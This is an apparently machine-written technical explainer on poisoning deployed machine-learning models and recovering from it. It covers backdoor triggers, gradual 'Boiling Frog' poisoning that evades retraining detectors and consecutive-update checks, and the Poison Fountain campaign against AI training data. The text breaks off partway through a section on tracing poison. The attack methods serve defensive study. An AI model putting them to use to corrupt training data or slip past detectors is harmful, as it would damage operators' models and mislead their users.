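# Recovering machine-learning models from poisoning on a schedule: methods, guarantees and costs

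## How a deployed model takes in poisoned data, and what recovery means

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker changes some of a machine-learning model's training data, or some of the updates computed from that data during training, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Many deployed models keep learning from new data after release, and each round of training gives the attacker another chance.

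One response to poisoning is periodic recovery, in which the operator cleans the model, restores an older copy or trains a new one at regular intervals, whether or not anyone has noticed an attack. Recovery here means any action meant to return a poisoned model to the behaviour it would have had without the poison. How well it works depends heavily on whether the operator still has clean data or a clean copy of the model.

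### The update loop

Operators keep training deployed models because the data the models receive keeps changing. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) tested a classifier of handwritten digits without updating it, rotating the test images a further four degrees at each step. After 15 steps, its accuracy had fallen from 99% to 46%. To avoid this kind of decline, operators repeatedly collect new data, often from the model's users, update the model on it and deploy the result.

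*Curie* (Laishram and Phoha, 2016) describes two ways to update a deployed model. In incremental updating, the operator adjusts the existing model as new examples come in. In periodic retraining, the operator stores new examples in a buffer and trains a new model from it after a fixed time or when performance drops below some threshold. Many systems combine the two by collecting a batch of examples and then fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the existing model on the new data instead of starting again. They do this mainly to save time. Li and colleagues cite an image network that takes about an hour to fine-tune and more than six days to train from scratch.

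In all of these, the attacker places crafted examples among the incoming data, and the model trains on them at the next update. Sometimes this takes no skill. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft built to learn language from its users and that learned offensive statements from them.

Suppose a news site takes stories from the public and uses a text classifier to sort each headline into one of 41 categories, such as politics, travel or wellness. Contributors propose the category, and the editors check only a few. On the first of every month, the operator updates the classifier with the past month's headlines and the categories they ran under, so the update period, the time between two scheduled updates, is one month. The site is hypothetical, but its scale comes from Wang and Feizi (2023), who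 in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* simulated monthly updates on 191,939 headlines that HuffPost published over 71 months, about 2,700 a month. They tested each model only on headlines newer than its training data. An attacker can poison such a site's classifier without breaking into anything, by submitting headlines under misleading categories and waiting for the next update.

### What the attacker wants

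The crudest aim of poisoning is to make the model worse at everything. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this availability poisoning. In its example, researchers fed a spam filter "spam" messages containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to discard legitimate mail. On the news site, an attacker could flood the month's submissions with random categories. This would lower clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right, and NIST notes that standard performance metrics usually reveal such attacks. In language models the damage can be more gradual. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the loss of quality on clean text grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share of the training data.

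A targeted attack changes the answer on a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. Suppose a company wants headlines about its product recalls to land in the comedy section, where few people will look for them. If the classifier misfiles 20 headlines out of 2,700, accuracy falls by 0.7 percentage points, which an operator could easily put down to a slow news month. NIST describes a more serious case from industrial control. Operators often retrain their attack detectors on data from the running plant, to keep up with drift in the sensors. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during that period teaches the detector to treat them as normal, and a real attack later goes unnoticed. (NIST files this under availability, though its effect looks closer to a targeted attack.)

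The third aim is to plant a backdoor, which is poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. The attacker might submit headlines containing an odd phrase, all labelled as politics, until the classifier learns to associate the phrase with politics. The attacker can then get any headline classified as politics by adding the phrase. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. When Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the initial training data for image classifiers, their backdoors succeeded at least 99% of the time. Accuracy on clean inputs did not fall, so an operator who monitored only that accuracy would not notice the attack.

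### Why poison accumulates

When each model starts from the last, an error in one month's model becomes part of the starting point for the next. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, write a broad class of such updates as a single rule. The new parameters are those that minimise the average loss on the current data plus a penalty for moving away from the previous parameters. For a model with one parameter and a squared loss, the rule reduces to a weighted average:

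wₜ = ρ · wₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ) · mₜ

Here wₜ is the parameter after month t, mₜ is the value that best fits that month's data, and ρ, between 0 and 1, grows with the strength of the penalty. If an attacker shifts every month's best fit by the same amount, δ, then after t poisoned months the model is off by (1 − ρᵗ) · δ. With ρ at 0.8, the error is 20% of δ after one month, 74% after six and 93% after a year. No single update moves the model by more than 20% of δ, so a check that compares each model only with its predecessor may never raise an alarm.

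By the same arithmetic, if the attacker poisons one month and then stops, each clean update multiplies the remaining error by 0.8, so six of them reduce the original 20% to about 5%. When Li and colleagues tried three backdoor attacks on neural networks, using two image datasets, the attack success rate also declined over later clean updates in each case. The backdoor stayed intact when the attacker kept poisoning enough of every batch.

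An operator may not be able to rely on that decline. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that further pretraining on clean data did not remove a backdoor from a language model. One possible reason for the difference is that Li and colleagues kept changing the data between updates, and they found that larger changes made the network forget its backdoor faster. An attacker can also deliberately build up the effect of poison across updates. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) poisoned an image classifier over 1,000 small updates while its accuracy looked normal, and then one more update cut its accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%.

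A model trained from scratch each month doesn't build on the previous one, but the poison is still in the archive, so every new model trains on it again. If an attacker submits 50 bad headlines a month on top of the usual 2,700, the poisoned share stays at about 1.8%, while the count reaches 600 within a year. For language models, the count seems to matter more than the share. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) puts the number of documents needed to open a backdoor at 250. That figure won't carry over to a headline classifier, which is very different, but a low, steady share is still little reassurance if the archive keeps growing.

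Timing also affects how well defences work. If the same 600 headlines were all sent in a single month, they would make up 18% of that month's data. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) argues that most standard defences are unsuited to models that learn batch by batch, because they assume that only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned. Hu and Duan prove that rules of the kind above sometimes cannot guarantee convergence when an attacker can reach a fixed share of all updates.

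### Scheduled and reactive recovery

Reactive recovery starts when somebody detects an attack. *PDLRecover* (2025) describes an example from federated learning, in which many clients train one shared model by sending updates to a server. The server stores the model and the clients' updates from every round, and after an attack it uses that history to estimate what the model would have been without the attack. Scheduled recovery runs at set times, whether or not anyone has detected an attack. The time between two scheduled recoveries is the recovery interval, and it can span several update periods. For example, the news site might update its model monthly and recover it every quarter.

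Scheduled recovery comes from work on replicated servers, where several machines run copies of one service and outvote any that are faulty. Voting fails once too many machines are compromised, and a patient attacker can compromise them one at a time. Castro and Liskov's system, described in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, therefore restores machines routinely. It tolerates any number of faults over its lifetime, provided that fewer than a third of the machines become faulty within one "window of vulnerability". *BASE*, a related system, recovers its machines periodically even when there is no reason to suspect a fault.

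*Resilient Intrusion Tolerance through Proactive and Reactive Recovery* (Sousa, Bessani and colleagues, 2007) argues for combining scheduled and reactive recovery. Reactive recovery lets a system deal with a machine that is visibly attacking it without waiting for that machine's scheduled turn, and scheduled recovery clears dormant faults that reactive recovery alone would never clear. In the paper's design, reserving time for reactive recoveries lengthens the gap between scheduled ones.

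The argument applies fairly well to models. If poison lowers the headline classifier's accuracy in the first week of the quarter, the operator has no reason to wait until the end of the quarter to recover the model. But a backdoor may give no visible sign until somebody uses the trigger, so the detection lag, the time between the first poisoned update and its discovery, can be very long. Detection tools may not shorten it much. Li and colleagues ran two backdoor detectors on models with three kinds of backdoor, and both detectors caught all three. After clean fine-tuning, the detectors missed the backdoor in five of the six combinations, apparently because they search for a trigger that works nearly every time and the fine-tuning had made the triggers less reliable.

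A server reloads a copy of its software that nobody has tampered with, but a model's restore point, meaning a saved model together with the record of the data behind it, may already be poisoned. Suppose the attack on the news site begins in March. If the operator restores the 1 June copy on 1 July, the site gets back a model that has already taken in three months of poison. Recovering more often doesn't help unless the operator can also restore a copy from before the attack or find and remove the poison.

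### Four kinds of guarantee

Researchers make four quite different promises about recovered models, and a method that keeps one of them may do nothing for the others.

The strictest definition of recovery requires the recovered model to be the same as one that never trained on the poison. Since training involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, "the same" means that both procedures produce any given model with the same probability. Removing the poison and retraining from scratch on the remaining data meets this definition by construction. Unlearning methods, which change a trained model so that chosen examples no longer influence it, are designed to meet or approximate this definition with less computation.

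The guarantee covers only the poison that the defender has found. If the news site finds 540 of the 600 bad headlines, its identified share is 90%. The guarantee holds for those 540, but the other 60 still influence the new model, and they may be enough for a backdoor. Wang and Feizi also allow for attackers who remove clean examples as well as insert bad ones. The guarantee doesn't help with the removed examples, because retraining can't restore a headline that the site never collected.

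A weaker promise bounds the distance between the parameters of the recovered model and those of a clean one. Li and colleagues begin with how far poison can move a model in the first place:

‖θ_poisoned − θ_clean‖ ≤ α·G / (α·σₚ + (1 − α)·σ_b)

In this bound, α is the poisoned share of the data, G measures how strongly the attacker's objective pulls on the clean model, and σₚ and σ_b measure the upward curvature of the attacker's loss and the ordinary loss. The paper then shows that fine-tuning on clean data brings the model within any chosen distance ε of the clean one, in a number of steps that grows as 1/ε. The proof requires both losses to be strongly convex (shaped like a single bowl), which the losses of deep networks are not. It also assumes that the attacker poisons only once and that the clean data comes from the original distribution.

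Their experiments suggest that the theory is a loose guide to real networks. In theory, a larger poisoned share should always take longer to remove. In the networks, backdoors survived more updates as the share rose from zero, but past a certain point, raising it further made them survive fewer. Even where the bound holds, it applies to parameters, and a trigger can still work when the distance in parameters is small. Ruling that out also requires a proof of how much behaviour can change over that distance.

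The third promise is that no attack within stated limits could have changed the model's prediction on a given input. Wang and Feizi limit the attack's earliness (how long ago it began) and its duration (how long it lasted), both counted in update periods, but not the number of poisoned examples. If the attacker poisons the headlines of March, April and May and the latest data is from August, the duration is three and the earliness is six. Their method trains a separate classifier on each recent stretch of data and takes a vote. With twelve classifiers, each trained on one month, an attack that began three months ago can have affected at most three of them, so the prediction is guaranteed if it has a large enough lead among the other nine. The operator doesn't repair the poisoned classifiers, which drop out of the vote as they age.

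This protection no longer holds when the attack lasts longer than the stated limit, and it never covers inputs on which the vote is close. It also assumes that the attacker can choose when to submit a headline but cannot backdate it. Even when the protection holds, the model's answer may be wrong, because the guarantee is only that an attacker could not have changed it.

The last kind of promise is that the expected share of time the model spends compromised stays below some figure. The nearest published result is an estimate, not a proven bound. In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025) modelled a traffic-sign classifier that becomes compromised by an attack or fault after 1,523 seconds on average. Reloading it from a safe copy every 300 seconds raised its expected reliability, the chance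 that an output is correct, from 0.848 to 0.920. Given the accuracies they measured for healthy and compromised classifiers, this implies that the share of time spent compromised falls from about half to a little under a tenth.

An average like this does not limit when the attacker can act, and an attacker with a backdoor may need only one moment. The estimate's accuracy also depends on the assumed rate of attack, which Wen and colleagues admit is hard to know. They compromised their classifiers by inserting random errors into the weights. Reloading a sound copy removes those errors completely, but if the saved copy already contains the poison, reloading it on a timer would not reduce the compromised time at all.

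## What the attacker can do over time, and when no update rule is enough

Every guarantee about a recovered model assumes some limit on the attacker, so an operator has to decide what limit to assume before choosing a method. An attacker who can poison only one update is a much smaller problem than one who can poison every update, watch the results and adjust. Against some attackers, no rule for updating the model on incoming data will correct it.

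### A detector that retrained every week

Some of the earliest evidence comes from network security. Operators of large networks look for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. One popular detector used principal components analysis (PCA), a method for finding the directions in which data varies most. The detector found the four main patterns in how traffic volume normally varied across all the network's links, and raised an alarm if too much of a new measurement didn't fit them.

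*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on this detector, using traffic data from Abilene, a US research network with 12 nodes. The data covered 54 links, measured every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week. The attacker controls one node and wants to flood a route from it without setting off the alarm. The detector trains on one week's traffic before judging the next week's, so the attacker adds junk traffic to the same route throughout the week before the flood. The amount of junk varies a lot, so PCA picks up variation along that route as one of the main patterns, and the flood then fits that pattern.

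On clean data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. Junk that increased traffic on the route's links by an average of 4% doubled the miss rate, and an average increase of 10% raised it to 24%. These figures come from a scheme that added more junk when the node's own traffic was above average. A simpler scheme, which switched at random between no junk and a fixed amount, raised the miss rate less.

The attacker did even better by poisoning gradually. In what Rubinstein and colleagues call a Boiling Frog attack, the attacker raised the volume by 5% each week, and after three weeks the flood had a 50% chance of going unnoticed.

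Regular retraining made this possible. Once one week's junk is in the training data, that amount of variation counts as normal, so a slightly larger dose the next week doesn't stand out. Discarding suspicious measurements before retraining may not help much, because the detector that flags them has already shifted. A detector trained once on clean traffic would have applied the same standard every week, but it would also have gone out of date.

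Using more than four patterns did not protect the detector. Rubinstein and colleagues planned to test robust versions of PCA, which give extreme measurements less influence. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues developed a defence for this type of detector in *Antidote* (2009). Limiting the influence of extreme measurements makes each week's poison less effective, but an attacker with enough weeks could probably respond with smaller steps.

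### Three limits on the attacker

Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Integrity Attack Case Study*, class this kind of poisoning as an integrity attack because the attacker wants the detector to miss things, not to disrupt ordinary users. Hu and Duan study the cruder aim of raising a model's overall error. Their formulation is simple enough to show which attackers an update rule can and can't handle.

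The rule they study is the one behind the weighted average in the previous section. In full, it is

wₜ = the w that minimises Lₜ(w) + ½ (w − wₜ₋₁)ᵀ Hₜ (w − wₜ₋₁)

where Lₜ(w) is the average loss on the data of update t and Hₜ is a matrix, the regulariser, that holds the new model near its predecessor. If Hₜ is zero, the model fits the current data and ignores its past. If it is infinite, the model doesn't move at all. Because Hₜ is a matrix, it can hold the model firmly in some directions and loosely in others. The defender chooses Hₜ at each update, and the attacker, who knows the current model and data, chooses how to change the data.

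Hu and Duan describe the attacker's reach by frequency, size and pattern:

- An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned updates, K, grows in proportion to the total number of updates, T. It is infrequent if K stays below some fixed number however long the system runs.
- The size, M, limits the expected sum of squared changes to the data in one poisoned update. An attack is bounded if M grows more slowly than T, and unbounded if it grows at least as fast.
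- An attack is shifted if its changes push the data in some direction on average, and non-shifted if they average out to zero.

These definitions assume a system that runs forever, so they can be awkward to apply to a real one. For example, an attacker who poisons one monthly update in every ten, forever, counts as frequent, while one who poisons ten updates and then stops counts as infrequent, even though both have poisoned ten updates after 100 months.

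| Frequency | Size | Pattern | What Hu and Duan prove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Shifted or non-shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Shifted or non-shifted | Convergence, with a check on consecutive updates |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Faster convergence, with a robust regulariser |

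Convergence here means the model's expected loss approaches the lowest possible value as updates continue. The table leaves out attacks that are both infrequent and bounded, because a defence against infrequent attacks of any size also works against these.

### Why the update rule fails against frequent attacks

The impossibility result, Theorem 3.1, states that there are learning problems in which no choice of regularisers can guarantee convergence under the frequent attacks in the top two rows. The proof needs only a model with one parameter. Suppose the news site also learns the average time that readers spend on a story, and an attacker adds δ seconds to every month's data. Let ρₜ be the weight on the old estimate in month t, which the operator can now change from month to month, and let e₀ be the error at the start. After T months, the expected error is

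δ + (ρ₁ · ρ₂ · … · ρ_T) · (e₀ − δ)

Suppose the first estimate is 10 seconds too high and the attacker adds 2 seconds. If the product of the weights falls to zero, the original error disappears, but the attacker's 2 seconds remain permanently. If the product settles at 0.5, the error settles at 6 seconds, compared with 5 seconds without an attack. A rule that responds to new data enough to correct its own mistakes therefore also takes on the attacker's full shift.

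If readers spend 60 seconds on a story and an attacker adds 2, the data are the same as if readers had really spent 62. No learner can distinguish the two cases from those data alone, whatever its update rule. The operator needs something from outside the stream, such as a copy of the model from before the attack or a sample of readers whom the site times itself.

If the noise averages out to zero, the best possible average of T equally noisy monthly values divides its variance by T. An attacker whose noise variance grows as fast as T cancels that benefit, and the expected squared error stays above a fixed level. This attacker seems less realistic, because most systems can reject extreme values, such as a three-week reading time for a news story. A small, steady shift is much easier to produce, and the theorem already applies to it.

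The theorem is also limited because its proof uses an extreme case of a frequent attack, in which the attacker poisons every update. Hu and Duan have shown that no guarantee can cover all frequent attackers, but not that an attacker who reaches 10% of updates can defeat every rule. Failure to converge may not matter much either. In the example, the estimate ends up 2 seconds off, which may be accurate enough for the site.

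The proof assumes that every update's clean data comes from the same distribution. This assumption does little to weaken an impossibility result, because learning is easier when the data doesn't drift and the rule fails even then. It matters more for the defences, which only work if it holds.

### Comparing consecutive updates

An obvious defence against infrequent attacks is to reject any update that moves the model unusually far. But an update may do so either because the new data is poisoned or because clean data is correcting a model that earlier poison had corrupted.

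Hu and Duan's check separates these cases by comparing the latest move with the one before. With one parameter and a constant weight ρ, the idea reduces to a line of algebra. If mₜ is the value that best fits month t's data, then

(wₜ − wₜ₋₁) − ρ · (wₜ₋₁ − wₜ₋₂) = (1 − ρ) · (mₜ − mₜ₋₁)

The right-hand side depends only on the last two months' data, so older poison in the model does not affect it. For example, let ρ be 0.8 and the correct value be zero. If an old attack has left the model at 12.5, two clean months move it down by 2.5 and then by 2, and the score is −2 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 0. If the model is at zero and a poisoned month then pulls it up by 2, the score is 2. The latest move has the same size in both cases, but only the move caused by new poison gets a high score. For larger models, the check works the same way, using matrices built from the regularisers and the curvature of the loss,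 and compares the two moves only in directions that both months' data can inform.

A high score does not show which of the two months was poisoned, so the algorithm discards both and returns to the model from before them. This requires a short history, which takes about 3p² numbers to store in full for a model with p parameters. Even a linear classifier with 76,800 weights would need about 18 billion numbers, so Hu and Duan approximate the curvature with one number per parameter, which makes storage grow only in proportion to p.

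For linear regression, they prove that the model's expected squared error after T updates is at most of order K²/(qT), where q is the allowed chance of ever raising a false alarm. The proof assumes that the attacker changes only the labels, that one true set of parameters fits every month, and that the clean data is informative in every direction. Under this bound, doubling the number of poisoned updates quadruples the wait for the same accuracy. That wait could be impractical for the news site, where 100 monthly updates take more than eight years, so the result is more useful for a system that updates every hour.

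The alarm threshold in the proof is also very loose. It equals the typical size of the score on clean data multiplied by √(T/q), where T is the number of updates and q is the chance of a false alarm. For 100 updates and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the multiplier is about 45. Hu and Duan give a tighter threshold for noise that rarely takes extreme values. In their experiments, they use a rule of thumb instead and flag any score more than 2.5 times the average of the previous five.

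They tested this rule on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small labelled photographs, splitting the 50,000 training images of each into 100 updates of 500. For CIFAR-100, they trained only a linear layer on 768 features from a fixed, pretrained network. For CIFAR-10, they trained a small network from scratch. In each test, an attacker poisoned ten randomly chosen updates, and the check caught all ten. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with the check stayed close to that of an unattacked model. Accuracy looked stable during the attacks, so accuracy alone would have been a poor way to detect them.

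The CIFAR-100 attacker, however, added 10 to every feature of every image in a poisoned update, a change so large that a check of the feature averages would probably have caught it too. The algebra above suggests that an attacker could evade detection by shifting the data gradually, in another Boiling Frog attack. Since the score depends on the difference between consecutive months, shifting the data by one more unit each month produces a score of only 0.2 every time. After a year the shift has reached 12 units, which would have scored 2.4 if introduced all at once. The convergence guarantee holds only if the attacker eventually stops.

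Genuine changes in the data cause the opposite problem. If an election suddenly changes political headlines, the score may jump, and the operator would discard two months of good data.

### Noise in every update

If nearly every update contains a little poison, rejecting suspicious updates would leave almost nothing to train on. Hu and Duan instead change the regulariser to defend against frequent, bounded noise with no consistent direction. Their attacker puts the noise where it moves the model most. In linear regression, this tends to be a direction where the training data varies little, so small changes to the labels have a large effect on the fit. The defence regularises the model more strongly in the most exposed directions, until the same amount of noise would have an equal effect in each of them. The attacker then gains nothing by concentrating the noise on one of these directions.

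The standard regulariser used for comparison also converges under this attack. With either regulariser, the bound on the error caused by the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The robust version improves the constant, which under the standard regulariser depends on the single weakest direction. The proof covers a special case in which all the datasets vary along the same set of directions and the exposed directions stay the same over time.

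In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the attacker could add noise to all 100 updates, with a size limit of 2,000. By the same measure, the uniform shift in the earlier test was 38.4 million per poisoned update. Under the noise attack, the robust regulariser learned faster and lost less accuracy than both elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard regularised method, and iCaRL, which stores a few examples from each class and mixes them into later updates.

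Under the rare shifts, iCaRL did better than EWC because its stored clean examples stopped the model from moving all the way to the poisoned data. Under constant noise, iCaRL did significantly worse than the regularised methods. Hu and Duan attribute this to its lack of a regulariser, which let the attacker exploit the features the model was most sensitive to.

### An attacker who watches the model

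Convergence is a demanding guarantee, and an operator may be satisfied to know that the average error will stay below some level even if the attack never ends. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, compute an upper bound on this error for an attacker who sees the model's parameters at every step and uses them to choose each poisoned example. The attacker controls each incoming example with some fixed probability and must choose the poisoned example from a limited range.

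Their simplest learner is a running average, updated by the same kind of weighted rule as before. Suppose the true average is zero, and the attacker controls 2% of the examples and can submit any value from −10 to 10. Submitting 10 every time moves the long-run estimate to about 0.2. An attacker who can see the estimate does better by submitting 10 when it is above zero and −10 when it is below, which always pushes it further from zero.

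To limit every possible strategy at once, Bose and colleagues choose a function λ that assigns a number to each possible model. They then look for the largest value, over all models and all permitted poisoned examples, of

(loss of the current model) + (expected λ after the next update) − (λ now)

B denotes this largest value. At every step, the loss is at most B plus the expected fall in λ. Adding these inequalities over a long run leaves only the first and last values of λ, which have no effect on the long-run average. The long-run average loss is therefore at most B, whatever the attacker does.

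Any λ gives a valid ceiling in this way, but a poor choice gives a loose one. Under a technical condition, the best possible λ would give the exact worst case. Searching over all functions is impractical, so the method uses only quadratic ones, which makes the search a convex optimisation problem for the running average. For linear classifiers with two classes, the method needs further approximations, which can loosen the ceiling again. Bose and colleagues argue that the method extends to linear classifiers with more than two classes, and leave deep networks to future work.

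The tests used classifiers trained on pairs of image classes, with 1% to 5% of the examples poisoned. The attacks flipped labels or used the model's gradients to find damaging examples. In every test, the loss stayed below the certified ceiling. The true worst case therefore lies between the loss under the strongest attack tested and the ceiling. A gap between the two could exist either because the attacks were weak or because the ceiling is higher than necessary.

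The ceilings are also useful for designing the learner. Bose and colleagues tried five learning rates and five strengths of regularisation, and chose the settings that best balanced ordinary loss against the certified worst case. They did the same for a linear reward model that rates the helpfulness of a language model's responses. Both the certificates and the attacks showed that poorly chosen settings left the reward model much more exposed.

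A ceiling on the average still allows some very bad weeks. Assuming a fixed probability of poisoning also excludes an attacker who sends a year's worth of bad headlines in one month. Bose and colleagues thus limit only how much the attacker controls, whereas Wang and Feizi limit only the timing, through earliness and duration.

### One-time and continuing attacks

For scheduled recovery, the most important thing to know about an attack is whether it will continue after the model is restored. Suppose that the operator of the earlier weighted average, with ρ = 0.8, restores a perfectly clean model at the start of every quarter. If the attack was a single event, the first restoration removes its effect. If the attacker is still shifting every month's data by δ, the error rises to 20%, 36% and then 49% of δ over the next three updates. The average, 35% of δ, is much less than the full δ that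 the model would otherwise approach, but the operator has to keep recovering for as long as the attack continues.

Poison Fountain, a project that became public in January 2026, is an attempt to create a continuing attack. Its members want to damage AI systems because they consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity, Futurism reported. They ask website owners to hide links in their pages that lead web crawlers, which collect pages for training data, to a "practically endless stream" of poisoned material. According to an insider, this material consists of code with logic errors and other bugs. Research on the practicality of such attacks inspired the project, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*.

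A stream of poisoned text is harder to clean up than a fixed set of bad files. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an unaffiliated plugin for forum software, serves the project's material from a forum's own pages and keeps each batch for at most 24 hours before fetching more. A list of the bad text in last month's crawl would therefore miss most of what arrives this month. By default, though, the plugin also adds the poisoned pages to the forum's robots.txt file, which lists pages that crawlers should not visit, so crawlers that follow the file never collect the poison.

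Even an endless supply of poison reaches a model only if crawlers find it and it gets past the filters that companies apply before training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) introduces HALFLIFE, a method for estimating how much malicious content survives both stages, and finds that attackers could feasibly poison training data through public discussion pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traces the output of Poison Fountain and two similar tools into Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and on to a released training corpus. It also describes a tool that packages poisoned code into repositories and uploads them to GitHub, which is another route into models trained on public code.

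In Hu and Duan's terms, Poison Fountain is a frequent attack only if its material keeps getting into a steady share of updates. If it does, the attack is probably also shifted, since training on buggy code consistently pushes a model towards writing more of it. Even the simple learners Hu and Duan study have no guarantee against an attack that is both frequent and shifted. Large language models are very different from those learners, but the practical difficulty is similar. An operator who restores an older model but keeps crawling the same sites with the same filters will start collecting the poison again at the next update.

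## Keeping restore points and finding the poisoned data

An operator can only return to a model saved before the attack began, so much of the recovery work has to happen while nothing seems wrong.

### What to save

An operator can put an old model back into service from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights. To rebuild what the model learned afterwards, the operator also needs the data behind every update, exactly as the model trained on it, with the date each example arrived and the account, vendor or website that supplied it. The dates should come from the operator's own logs, since an attacker can put a false date on a submission. If a contributor turns out to be malicious, the record of sources lets the operator remove everything from that contributor, including examples that look harmless.

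The training settings and random seeds are also worth saving. Seeds are numbers that fix the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. With them, the operator can train with and without suspicious data and be fairly confident that chance did not cause the difference between the two models. The operator can also check the archive by rerunning an old update. If the result is very different from the saved model, somebody may have altered the weights or the data.

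The news site spends almost nothing on all this, because 2,700 headlines a month take up very little space. Large models are more expensive to archive. At two bytes per parameter, each copy of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 gigabytes, not including the training data.

### How long to keep restore points

Suppose update s is the first poisoned one, and the operator discovers the attack L update periods later. Every copy saved from update s onwards contains poison, and at discovery those copies are at most L periods old, so the operator needs a restore point more than L periods old. If the operator saves a copy at every update, the newest clean one is from update s − 1 and is L + 1 periods old.

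On the news site, an attack that begins in March first affects the update of 1 April. With a detection lag of five months, the operator finds out on 1 September, just after that day's update. The six copies from 1 April to 1 September all contain poison, and the newest clean copy is from 1 March. An operator who keeps only the last six copies has no clean copy to restore.

Saving copies less often can make the newest clean copy even older, up to L + k periods if the operator saves one every k updates. With copies on 1 January, 1 April and 1 July, the site would have to go back eight months, to the January copy.

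The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows L in advance. A reasonable compromise is to keep every monthly copy for a year and one copy per year after that. Recovering from a very long attack then loses more learning, but the operator still has a copy to return to.

Going back to 1 March discards everything the model learned from six months of headlines. If the attacker submitted 50 bad headlines a month, the operator loses 16,200 good ones to remove 300 bad ones. In the earlier weighted average with ρ = 0.8, the last six months would have supplied 74% of a clean model's parameter, so the restored model would be badly out of date.

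The operator can recover most of this by replaying the clean data, which means starting from the 1 March copy and repeating each monthly update without the poison. Any poison the operator has missed goes back into the model. If individual bad headlines are too hard to find, the operator can replay only headlines from trusted contributors, which is another reason to record sources.

### Rolling back one update at a time

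If the operator could detect poison immediately after each update, L would be zero and the copy from just before the update would be enough. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* describes such a procedure. The model learns a sequence of tasks, each a group of image classes, and keeps no examples from earlier tasks (hence "exemplar-free"). The attacker controls the data for one task and cannot see the model.

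In one simple version of the attack, the attacker blurs every image in half of a task's classes, so the model learns to tell the classes apart by their blur. The paper tested this on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each, by poisoning the third task. Final accuracy across all tasks fell from 60.5% to 46.0%. It fell from 62.3% to 43.8% on the earlier tasks and from 63.9% to 50.2% on the later ones. When the model trained on all the classes together, the same attack harmed only the poisoned classes.

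The procedure saves the weights before each task, trains on the task and then tests how the model has changed. If the test indicates poison, the operator restores the saved weights, skips the task and continues with the next one. The test doesn't rely on accuracy on held-out images, which gives little warning because those images come from the same poisoned batch.

The test's algorithm measures how the new weights change the network's activations, the values its layers compute, although the paper presents the test as a comparison of weights before and after training. The algorithm runs the task's images through the old and new models, measures how far the average activations have moved, and adds up these distances layer by layer. The running total tends to climb faster after training on poisoned data, and the algorithm expresses its steepness as an angle.

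To set a threshold, the operator chooses an early task assumed to be clean, trains on it several times with different seeds and records the angle each time. Any later task whose angle is above the threshold counts as poisoned.

| Threshold, from the clean runs | Attacks caught, all classes blurred | Attacks caught, half the classes blurred | False alarms on clean tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
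| Largest angle | 80% | 60% | 2.2% |
| 90th percentile | 85% | 70% | 2.2% |
| 75th percentile | 95% | 80% | 20% |

These figures come from a small test on CIFAR-100. The paper describes the test tasks as 92% clean and 8% poisoned, but its percentages fit 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones, in which case the 2.2% false-alarm rate is one false alarm. If only 8% of tasks were poisoned, about three-quarters of the alarms at the lowest threshold would be false. On the news site, a 20% false-alarm rate would mean discarding more than two good months of data a year.

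The 90th percentile wastes much less data but misses 30% of the attacks that blur half the classes. After a miss, an operator who keeps only one checkpoint overwrites the last clean copy when the next task begins. Operators who use task-level rollback therefore still need a longer archive.

The method also depends heavily on the task that sets the threshold. If that task contains poison, the threshold will probably be too high, and later attacks will pass. In the experiments, that task had as many classes as the tasks being tested, but real monthly data is much less regular. A legitimate but unusual month could easily exceed the threshold, as it could with Hu and Duan's check on consecutive updates.

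The attacks in these tests were also very heavy. Corrupting 80% of the images in the affected classes did much less damage than corrupting all of them. The results are therefore weak evidence about a backdoor that needs only a few examples.

Mixing 2,000 examples from a store of old data into the model's training stopped the attack from affecting other tasks, but accuracy on a fully blurred CIFAR-10 task still fell from 97.6% to 0.1%. The store was clean by design, because the attacker could reach only one task. An attacker who had poisoned earlier tasks might have put poisoned examples into the store too.

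### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Sometimes the first evidence of an attack is one wrong answer. Suppose an editor at the news site finds a product recall in the politics section and notices an odd phrase in its headline. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to trace such a mistake back to the training examples that caused it.

Testing the examples one at a time doesn't work well, because removing a single poisoned headline leaves all the others to teach the same lesson. Shan and colleagues search for groups instead:

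1. For each training example, estimate how the weights of the model's final layer would change if the model had to forget that example. Forgetting here means giving every class equal probability.
2. Sort the examples into two clusters, so that those with similar effects on the weights fall together.
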